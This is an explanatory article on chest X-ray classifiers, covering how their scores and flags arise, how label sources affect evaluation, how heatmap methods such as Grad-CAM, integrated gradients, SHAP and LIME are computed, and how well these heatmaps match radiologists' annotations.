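# Explaining chest X-ray classifiers and checking the explanations against clinical findings

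## What does a chest X-ray classifier output, and what would count as explaining it?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and gives a score for each abnormality on a fixed list. Radiologists call these abnormalities findings, and examples include fluid around a lung and an enlarged heart. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world, and since 2017 research groups have trained classifiers on public collections of more than 100,000 radiographs each. A score alone gives a doctor little to check, so many systems also show a heatmap laid over the image, a list of clinical features, an altered copy of the radiograph or a few sentences of reasoning. All of these are called explanations, but whether they explain the score depends on what the classifier actually computes.

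### From image to flag

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary classifier in enough detail to follow one radiograph through it. Software shrinks the radiograph to 320 by 320 grey pixels. A 121-layer network, DenseNet-121, turns those pixels into 1,024 grids of numbers, each 10 by 10. Each grid, called a feature map, records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The network averages each grid to a single number. For each of 14 findings, it then takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages and adds a constant.

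That sum is the logit, $z$. It can be any number, and it is larger when the network detects more evidence for the finding. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Each finding has its own sigmoid, so the 14 scores need not add up to 1, and a patient can score high for both fluid and an enlarged heart.

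A score is still not an answer. Each finding also has a threshold, and the classifier flags the finding when the score exceeds it. Chapagai and colleagues set each threshold on radiographs from the training hospital, at the value that gave the best F1. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are right, and sensitivity, the share of real cases that get a flag.)

This classifier's score is not the patient's chance of having the finding. Most findings are rare, so training counted each positive example up to eight times as heavily as a negative one. With a weight of eight, a network that fitted this objective perfectly would output 0.5 for a patient whose real chance was one in nine. The common heatmap methods work from the logit, while the doctor acts on the flag, and the heatmap does not show where the threshold lies.

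Six findings matter most in what follows:

- **Atelectasis**: part of a lung has lost air and shrunk. It often shows as a white band or patch near the base of the lung.
- **Consolidation**: fluid, pus or blood fills the air spaces, and the area turns solidly white.
- **Cardiomegaly**: the heart is enlarged, and its outline takes up too much of the width of the chest.
- **Edema**: fluid has collected in the lung tissue itself, usually as a haze on both sides.
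- **Effusion**: fluid lies between the lung and the chest wall. It whitens the bottom of the chest and blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs.
- **Pneumothorax**: air has entered that same space and the lung has collapsed inward. The sign is a thin line at the lung's edge with empty black beyond it, and it can be very faint.

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Its last feature maps keep the rough layout of the chest, so a heatmap is easy to extract. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches (400 in the version that Chapagai and colleagues trained) and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so numbers deep in the network are less closely tied to places in the image. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about the radiograph in words, with no fixed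 list of findings. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for an older design that doesn't generate text and would be more clearly called an "image-text model". That design learns to give a radiograph and its report similar codes, and it can score atelectasis by how well the image matches phrases such as "persistent atelectasis".

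### Where the labels come from

Researchers need labels to train a classifier and to grade it. An easy source is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, ran text-mining tools over the reports for 108,948 radiographs at the US National Institutes of Health. The tools picked out disease names, and hand-written grammar rules removed negated or doubtful mentions. On a separate set of human-annotated reports, the method reached an overall precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.91, though its recall for masses was only 0.40. This check measured how well the software read the reports, and nobody looked at the images as part of it.

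Discarding the uncertainty expressed in radiology reports loses a good deal of information. The labeler in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) keeps "uncertain" as a separate label for phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". In the paper's training data, nearly twice as many studies were labeled uncertain for consolidation as were labeled positive (12.8% against 6.8%).

The expensive way to label X-rays is to have a panel of radiologists read each image directly. In *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), three radiologists independently labeled each radiograph and drew a box around each localized finding, without any clinical information about the patient. For the test images, two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three readings and settled disagreements.

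Five public datasets recur in this research. The counts below follow the overview that Nguyen and colleagues compiled.

| Dataset | Radiographs | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | Extends ChestX-ray8 from 8 text-mined labels to 14 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Keeps "uncertain" as a label; a later add-on, CheXlocalize, supplies radiologists' outlines for part of it |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Includes the free-text reports |
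| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Radiologists read every image and boxed the findings |
| PadChest | 160,868 | Covers 174 findings; radiologists labeled 27% of the images by hand |

### Why the source of the labels changes the score

The usual measure of a classifier is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen radiograph with the finding than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike sensitivity, the AUROC does not depend on the score threshold for flagging a radiograph. Lowering that threshold flags more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

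Even the treatment of doubtful labels can move an AUROC. When Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain mentions of atelectasis as positive during training, their model reached 0.858, against 0.811 when they counted them as negative. (That was on 200 studies, and the confidence intervals overlap.)

In July 2026, Fytas and colleagues directly compared labels taken from images with labels taken from reports, using 650 radiographs from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without seeing the reports and the reports without seeing the images, and a senior radiologist resolved their disagreements about the images. The image and report labels disagreed surprisingly often. Of 165 radiographs with a positive image label for atelectasis, 123 had no positive report label. Of 148 with a positive report label for consolidation, 93 had no positive image label.

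The choice of labels affected the models' scores and, for some findings, their rankings. Mean AUROC for consolidation across all the models in the study was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. The model ranked first for consolidation against image labels ranked 13th against report labels. Among fine-tuned image-text models, which included several of the strongest performers, the two rankings for atelectasis were nearly unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the same order). For effusion, which is easy to see, the two rankings were nearly the same.

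The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to reading images without the clinical history. "Lung opacity" is the broad term for any area of increased density, and consolidation is one specific cause. A radiologist who knows the patient has a fever can report consolidation, while one who sees only the film may report just lung opacity. Fytas and colleagues don't say which source of labels is better, which seems right because image labels measure what a reader can see and report labels measure a clinical judgment. They also labeled 735 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and saw a similar pattern, with model rankings shifting more for atelectasis and consolidation than for effusion. However, the radiologists who labeled both sets all came from one institution, and only four findings, which didn't include pneumothorax, had enough cases for the main comparison.

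Researchers grade many explanations against regions that radiologists marked on the image, but this standard is less reliable for some findings because radiologists disagree about them. On the Cambridge images, the two radiologists' agreement was 0.15 for atelectasis and 0.67 for effusion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a report label rests partly on the patient's history, training can also reward a network for detecting traces of that history in the image, such as a tube or signs that the film was taken at the bedside, whether or not the disease itself is visible.

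A classifier that has learned such traces may fail where the traces differ, so researchers use external validation, which tests it on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Chapagai and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on CheXpert images from Stanford and VinDr-CXR images from Hanoi. Their DenseNet's AUROC, averaged over the findings that ChestX-ray14 shares with each test set, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels, which is another example of Fytas's point.

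The flags transferred much less well than the ranking. At the training hospital, the DenseNet caught 42% of edema cases. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it caught 0.8%, or one of 121 radiographs with edema. Its AUROC for edema there was still 0.83, because it still tended to score edema cases above the others. But nearly all the edema cases now scored below the threshold, which the AUROC alone would not show.

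### How heatmaps came in

In 2017, Wang and colleagues had labels naming the diseases in each image but not their locations, and drawing boxes on 100,000 radiographs was impractical. They trained a network on the labels alone. To locate each disease, they combined the network's feature maps into a single map, using the weights behind that disease's score. A radiologist boxed 1,600 findings on 983 images to check the predicted locations. Under the loosest criterion, a predicted box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. By that measure, the method located 99% of cardiomegaly findings and 46% of pneumothorax findings.

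Wang and colleagues used the map to locate disease. Later that year, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used much the same kind of map for model interpretation, presenting heatmaps as pictures of the areas that mattered most to the prediction. The paper drew attention because its network had a higher F1 score than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 images. A radiologist wrote the heatmap captions. One heatmap shows a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube, which drains the trapped air, and the caption says the model detected the abnormal lung.

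Perhaps it did. But the drain is on that side as well, and a warm patch over the right chest fits either story.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Suppose that most of the patients labelled with a pneumothorax in a training set already had a chest drain. A drain appears as a bright, crisp line, which is far easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so a network could perform well by detecting drains. The drain would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Researchers have looked for this shortcut in real classifiers. Suppose the network is then given a new radiograph with a pneumothorax on the right and a drain in place. The score is high, the flag is correct, and the heatmap highlights the right side of the chest.

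The heatmap is *plausible*, meaning that it agrees with what a clinician would point to. Its peak may even fall inside the box a radiologist drew around the pneumothorax, and it would then pass a test that compares heatmaps with boxes.

*Faithfulness* is agreement with what drove the output, and whether this map is faithful depends on how one reads it. It may be accurate as a claim about location, since the drain is in the highlighted area. But a clinician would naturally take it to mean that the collapsed lung produced the score, which is false. The map is too coarse to show whether the score came from the drain or the lung. Each cell of its 10-by-10 grid spans a tenth of the image's width, so the drain and the trapped air can easily share cells. To find out, one has to paint out the drain, leave the lung alone and see whether the score drops. Even a carefully drawn radiologist's box can't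 replace that experiment.

An explanation can also be judged by its *usefulness*, meaning whether it helps its reader make better decisions. In this case it probably does harm. The patient with the drain has already been treated. A later patient with a fresh pneumothorax and no drain needs the flag, but their score may stay low, and a doctor who was impressed by the earlier heatmap has more reason to believe that score. Measuring usefulness requires a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the explanation under controlled conditions.

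An explanation can also have some of the three properties without the others. A heatmap that highlights the letter marker in the corner of the film looks absurd to a radiologist, but it may be entirely faithful. An engineer could use it to fix the training data, even if it doesn't help a clinician treat the patient.

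## How is a heatmap computed from a classifier?

In a network like the DenseNet-121 above, the usual heatmap comes from the same calculation that produces the score. Other methods trace the score back to individual pixels, or run altered copies of the radiograph through the network and record how the score changes. Different methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction, and their formulas explain much of the difference.

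### The class activation map

Write $A_k(u,v)$ for the number in row $u$ and column $v$ of the network's $k$-th feature map. Each map has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, here 10 and 10. With $w_{kc}$ for the learned weights and $b_c$ for the added constant, called the bias, the logit for finding $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped them, so that the sum over feature maps comes first, separately at each location:

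$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$$

This grid is the class activation map, or CAM. Putting it back into the first formula and moving the bias across gives

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c)$$

(Zhou and colleagues summed each feature map instead of averaging it and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself.)

Summing the map's values therefore gives the logit, apart from two constants that are the same for every patient. Chapagai and colleagues point out that this makes the map a spatial breakdown of the evidence already summed in the score, not a second measurement of it. A doctor who sees a high score and then a strong CAM still has only one piece of evidence, though the map also shows where in the grid that evidence lies.

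Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that don't end in an average. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weight with a gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes when a number inside the network changes. They averaged this gradient over the grid and kept only the positive part of the result:

$$\alpha_{kc}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad L_c(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_{kc}A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

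In the DenseNet, raising any one cell of $A_k$ by 1 raises that map's average by $1/HW$ and the logit by $w_{kc}/HW$. The gradient is the same in every cell, so $\alpha_{kc}=w_{kc}/HW$ and $L_c=\max(0,M_c)/HW$. Software rescales the map before showing it, which removes the factor $1/HW$. Grad-CAM is therefore the positive part of the CAM for this kind of network. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs, and the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015, compared with a largest map value of 31.25.

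Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. Keeping them raised the error rate for locating objects in photographs from 60% to 75%. Dropping them makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but in a radiograph a negative cell may be a sign that the finding is absent, which a reader would want to know.

### A 2-by-2 example

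Take a tiny network with two feature maps, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The averages of the two feature maps are 1 and 0.5. The logit is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.56. The map sums to 3, which matches the identity, 4 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 3.

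Grad-CAM lights up the top-left cell and leaves the other three blank. The bottom-right cell counted against the finding, but in the picture it looks exactly like the two cells that counted for nothing. Now triple the value in $A_2$, from 2 to 6. The logit falls to −0.25 and the score to 0.44, while the heatmap doesn't change at all. (Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a version with the sign of the gradients flipped, which would light up the bottom-right cell instead.)

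Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is 1. A radiograph with very weak evidence for a finding can therefore show a patch as bright as it would with overwhelming evidence.

Averaging the gradients does no harm when they are equal everywhere, but some networks give each location its own weight. Suppose a single feature map has a 2 in the top-left cell and a 2 in the bottom-right, and the network weights those cells by 3 and −1 and the rest by 0. The first cell adds 6 to the logit and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and highlights both cells equally. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient:

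$$L^{\text{HiRes}}_c(u,v)=\sum_k\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}\,A_k(u,v)$$

In the example this gives 6 and −2, which is what each cell contributed. Draelos and Carin also proved that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap, up to scale, on the last feature maps of a network that averages each map and then weights the averages, so their criticism doesn't apply to the usual DenseNet-121 heatmap.

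### Why the map is so coarse

Each cell of a 10-by-10 map covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 320-pixel radiograph, or a square about 3.5 centimetres wide on a 35-centimetre detector. The thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is roughly one pixel wide at this scale, if it is still visible after the image is shrunk, so a map with 100 cells cannot outline it. Interpolation turns the cells into smooth blobs, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

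Each cell in the last layer of DenseNet-121 also depends on a much larger area of the radiograph than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, because filters in the preceding layers combine values from neighbouring positions. A bright cell therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from those pixels, even though the sum identity is exact for the feature grid.

Researchers noticed the effect of resolution early. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from a network so that its grid was 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, then added a new layer and retrained it. Its error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Selvaraju and colleagues found that bicycles went unmarked on a 14-by-14 grid, probably because they are so thin.

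### Following the gradient back to the pixels

The obvious way to get a finer map is to carry the gradient all the way back to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced this plain-gradient map for image classifiers. The software runs the radiograph $x$ through the network once, computes how much the logit would change for a tiny change in each pixel, and drops the sign:

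$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

These maps have full resolution but look like static. Draelos and Carin note that the noise keeps them from being specific to a class in practice, which is a problem when a classifier predicts 14 findings and each needs its own explanation. A gradient also measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a pixel, which can differ a lot from how much that pixel contributed. If a large effusion has already saturated the relevant units, small changes to its pixels barely change the output, so the gradient is close to zero on the evidence that mattered most.

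Integrated gradients deals with the plateau by starting from an image with no evidence in it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline image $x'$, for example a black one, and blend it step by step into the real image. At each step the software computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by how far that pixel moved:

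$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The values add up to $z_c(x)-z_c(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The map therefore divides up a score the doctor already has, as a CAM does.

The method's weak point is the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel doesn't differ from it, so the first factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however the network used it. In a pneumothorax, the trapped air is nearly black, and it is half of what a radiologist looks for. Sundararajan and colleagues derive the method from a set of axioms, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds further derivations, but these don't settle which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the type of method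 and the path between the two images in advance, so the result still rests on assumptions.

SHAP starts from a different idea, the Shapley value from game theory, which is a rule for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are pixels. Pixel $i$ gets its average effect on the output over every possible set $S$ of the other $n-1$ pixels:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

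Here $v(S)$ is the output when the network has only the pixels in $S$. A 320-pixel radiograph has 102,400 pixels, so no computer can go through all the sets. Expected gradients estimates the answer by running integrated gradients with many real radiographs as baselines and averaging:

$$\phi_i\approx\mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

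Chapagai and colleagues used 50 radiographs from the training hospital as the background and drew 100 random samples for each explanation. With this background, black air can get credit because the same spot is usually grey in other patients. But the heatmap also depends on which radiographs are in the background. If a new hospital frames the chest differently, part of the heatmap will reflect the framing. The intermediate images are also blends of two chests, and the network was not trained on such images.

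### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image, ran the network again and recorded how the output changed. For a region $R$ the attribution is

$$S(R)=z_c(x)-z_c(x\text{ with }R\text{ greyed out})$$

The software slides the square across the image and colours each position by how much the classifier's score drops. A 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time takes 361 runs of the classifier on a 320-pixel radiograph. Choosing the size of the square takes judgment. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels on photographs and settled on 35.

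Occlusion is the most direct of the methods because it changes the image and measures the effect on the score. Its main weakness is that the change has side effects. A grey square over a black lung looks a bit like consolidation and could raise the score it was meant to lower. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If there is fluid on both sides and either side is enough to produce a high score, the score may stay high when only one side is hidden at a time.

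RISE hides many places at once, which helps with duplicates. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of random masks. The software switches the cells of a small grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it a little and multiplies the image by it. With $N$ masks $m_j$ and classifier output $f$, the value of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x\odot m_j)\,m_j(i)$$

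*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score as the average output over the masks that left pixel $i$ visible. The main weakness is that the maps are diffuse, because a pixel in the empty corner of the film gets roughly the average output over all masks, say 0.40, rather than zero, while a pixel over the effusion might get 0.45. With too few masks, random noise can obscure that difference.

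LIME also hides random parts of the image, but fits a simple model to the results. It first cuts the image into superpixels, irregular patches of similar brightness. Chapagai and colleagues blacked out random sets of them 1,000 times per radiograph. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches were visible ($s_j=1$) or hidden ($s_j=0$), and gives most weight to the images closest to the original:

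$$f(x_s)\approx\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j s_j$$

Each $\beta_j$ sets the colour of its superpixel, so the heatmap depends on how the software divided the image. If one superpixel contains both a chest drain and the pleural line beside it, they share a coefficient, and LIME can't separate their effects. A linear model also can't represent two superpixels mattering only in combination.

Costs differ enormously. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on 224-pixel photographs, averaged over eight networks:

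| Method | Needs access to | Finest detail | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Cell of the feature grid | 27 ms |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Pixel | 32 ms |
| GradientSHAP, a form of expected gradients | Gradients | Pixel | 33 ms |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Pixel | 480 ms |
| RISE | Output only | Soft random mask | 670 ms |
| LIME | Output only | Superpixel | 1.5 s |
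| Occlusion | Output only | The sliding square | 11 s |

### Why transformers need other methods

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra, the class token. In each layer, tokens draw on one another according to weights called attention. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained computes all 14 logits from the class token alone. It doesn't average over a grid, so the sum identity no longer holds.

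Grad-CAM can still be run on the 400 patch tokens, arranged as a 20-by-20 grid, but the result depends on which layer the tokens come from. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" may therefore have computed different things. If the network's head uses only the class token, patch tokens taken after the last layer have zero gradient, because they can no longer influence that token. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens that enter the last attention step. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) uses the patch tokens from the end of the last block, which can only work if the head also uses those tokens.

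Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves. Let $P_\ell$ be the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention patterns (its "heads"). Each token also carries its old content forward, which the identity matrix $I$ represents. Rollout multiplies the layers together, starting from $R_0=I$:

$$R_\ell=\tfrac12\,(P_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1}$$

The class token's row of the final table gives how much of each patch reached the class token. The formula doesn't contain the score $z_c$, so a radiograph gets the same rollout map for effusion as for cardiomegaly, and the map doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that attention is only part of how information moves through the network.

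Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a remedy in 2021 that brings the finding back in. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and distributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. Their method multiplies the relevance $\rho_\ell$ of each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit, keeps the positive part and averages over the heads:

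$$\bar P_\ell=I+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla P_\ell\odot\rho_\ell\big)^{+}$$

It then multiplies the layers together, much as rollout does. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which uses a rule of this kind, explains that removing the negative contributions resolves an ambiguity in plain rollout. As with Grad-CAM, this removes evidence against the finding from the heatmap.

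AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the sign and works out relevance rules for attention itself. An attention layer multiplies its weights by the content of the tokens, and AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. The softmax, the function that turns raw match scores $Z_{ij}$ between tokens into attention weights $P_{ij}$, gets a linear approximation. In simplified form the rule is

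$$R_{Z_{ij}}=Z_{ij}\Big(R_{P_{ij}}-P_{ij}\sum_k R_{P_{ik}}\Big)$$

The bracket is positive only when a weight carries more relevance than expected from its size alone. The main limitation of these rules is that they cover only standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues could run AttnLRP and rollout on just one of the seven transformers they compared, because the newer designs compute attention differently.

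### What the 2026 comparisons found

Nishankar and colleagues ran all 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs and ranked them by localization on each network. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between the convolutional network and the transformer least like it, the correlation was 0.17. How well a method localizes on a DenseNet is therefore weak evidence of how well it will localize on a transformer.

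The methods built for transformers did not perform best. On the standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box around the object in 93% of images, against 83% for AttnLRP and 64% for rollout. However, the objects were so large and central that a random point would have fallen inside the box about 61% of the time. On a stricter measure, the share of the heat inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.56, and no method tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM also did badly on one family of transformers that uses a less computationally demanding form of attention. On the larger model in that family, its peak fell inside the box in only 55% of images.

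Small changes to a heatmap formula can greatly affect its performance. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that divides by a mix of higher-order derivatives, did nearly as well as Grad-CAM on the convolutional network (97% against 98%) but fell to 49% on the standard transformer. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to the denominator, which can come close to zero when every patch affects the logit.

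*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. The paper also proposes a new method, which could bias the comparison, but its finding agrees with that of Nishankar and colleagues.

There is less evidence from medical images. On blood cells and breast ultrasound, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found Grad-CAM more precise than a gradient-weighted form of rollout, which gave scattered maps. Grad-CAM seems less dependable on chest radiographs. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For their transformer, Grad-CAM's values barely correlated with those from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62). They therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer,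 and didn't try rollout, AttnLRP or any other method designed for transformers.

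## Do heatmaps point where radiologists point?

Researchers usually test a heatmap by comparing it with an annotation, a box or outline that radiologists drew around the finding. This tests the heatmap's plausibility. The meaning of the result depends on the scoring method and on how well a map made without the patient's X-ray would score.

### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the hit rate, also known as the pointing game. It is the share of findings for which the brightest pixel of the heatmap lies inside the annotation.

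Other scores use the whole map. Let $B$ be the annotation and let $A$ be the hot region, meaning all pixels brighter than some cutoff. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the area that the two share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*PSF-Med* (2026) splits the same overlap into two parts, coverage ($|A\cap B|/|B|$, the share of the finding that is hot) and precision ($|A\cap B|/|A|$, the share of the hot region that lies on the finding). The mass share needs no cutoff. It adds up the heat $S_i$ inside the annotation and divides by all the heat in the image:

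$$\text{mass share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Suppose a radiologist outlines a nodule about 2 centimetres across, which covers 400 pixels on a 320-pixel-wide radiograph. The heatmap's hot region has 900 pixels, and 300 of them fall on the nodule. Together the two regions cover 400 + 900 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.30. This is low even though the hot region covers 75% of the nodule, because only 33% of the hot region falls on the nodule (its precision). The heatmap scores a hit only if its brightest pixel is one of the 300 on the nodule.

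The mass share can look even worse. If the heat averages 0.9 on the 300 shared pixels, 0.6 on the other 600 hot pixels and a barely visible 0.01 everywhere else, the faint background holds 62% of the heat because it covers 101,500 pixels. The nodule's share is only 16%, though a completely flat map would score 0.4%.

The highest possible IoU is also low for small findings. One cell of a 10-by-10 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024 pixels, so if the map highlighted only one cell and the whole nodule was inside it, the IoU would be 0.39. The cutoff can lower this maximum much further. *PSF-Med* keeps the hottest tenth of the image, which is 10,240 pixels at this size, so no map could score above 0.04 on this nodule.

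The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, rejects IoU for attention maps and reports hit rates instead. The choice is reasonable, because a model can use the right region without tracing its edge. But a map can score a hit by luck, because even an almost flat map has a brightest pixel, and that pixel can easily fall inside a large annotation.

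### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Stanford researchers published CheXlocalize, the founding study in this area, in 2022. It used both IoU and hit rate. Two board-certified radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines of the findings on 668 test radiographs from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark, which gives a realistic ceiling for a heatmap.

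The team tested seven heatmap methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three kinds of convolutional network. They ran the other four only on DenseNet-121. These were occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image) and Eigen-CAM (which extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score). Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally performed best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% below.

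Those figures are somewhat higher than an ordinary classifier would get, because the team averaged the heatmaps of many trained networks. The best single network had a lower IoU on every finding. The team also scored only radiographs that really had the finding, so that a classification error wouldn't count against the heatmap. That is fair to the method, but it leaves out the heatmaps on false alarms, which a doctor most needs to question.

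The results differed a lot by finding:

- **Lung lesions** had the largest gap. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% below.
- **Support devices**, such as tubes and pacemakers, had a hit rate of 0.355 and an IoU of 0.163. The classifier recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969.
- **Pneumothorax, cardiomegaly and an enlarged cardiomediastinum** (the heart and the tissue around it) were easy for the radiologists to point to. Their hit rate was above 0.9 on each of these, as it was for support devices.
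- **Atelectasis and consolidation** went the other way on IoU, and Grad-CAM significantly beat the radiologists. For consolidation its score was 128% higher.

The support devices show that a classifier can detect a finding well while its heatmap localizes it poorly. The consolidation result probably reflects the reference more than the heatmap. Grad-CAM scored 128% higher than the three benchmark radiologists, so they had less than half its overlap with the two reference radiologists. Consolidation has vague edges, so a big smooth patch over the lower lung may overlap with one radiologist's outline better than another radiologist's careful drawing does. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

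A radiologist reviewing the maps with the team noticed that they were too large, ignored anatomical boundaries and often merged separate patches of disease. The team then measured the size and shape of each outline and related them to the IoU. IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated. It was also 0.26 lower for irregular shapes. Some of the size effect is arithmetic, since any blob will overlap more with a bigger target. But the gap between the maps and radiologists marking the same targets also depended on size and shape.

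The team also reported that heatmaps were better when the classifier was more confident, and suggested that they might be safer to use in those cases. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Across all findings, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and IoU was 0.285. Part of that correlation arose because the software blanked the heatmap whenever the score fell below a cutoff, which set the IoU to zero. When the team instead measured hits on radiographs that had the finding, higher confidence went with better localization for only four of the ten findings.

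Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with their own classifiers and again found a gap. On 520 findings from the human benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for their DenseNet and 0.381 for their vision transformer, against 0.888 for the radiologists. Their results also complicate the link between confidence and hit rate. Across all 827 outlined findings from Stanford, the hit rate was 0.541 for the DenseNet and 0.368 for the transformer. On the findings each model flagged, it rose to 0.687 for the DenseNet but fell to 0.151 for the transformer.

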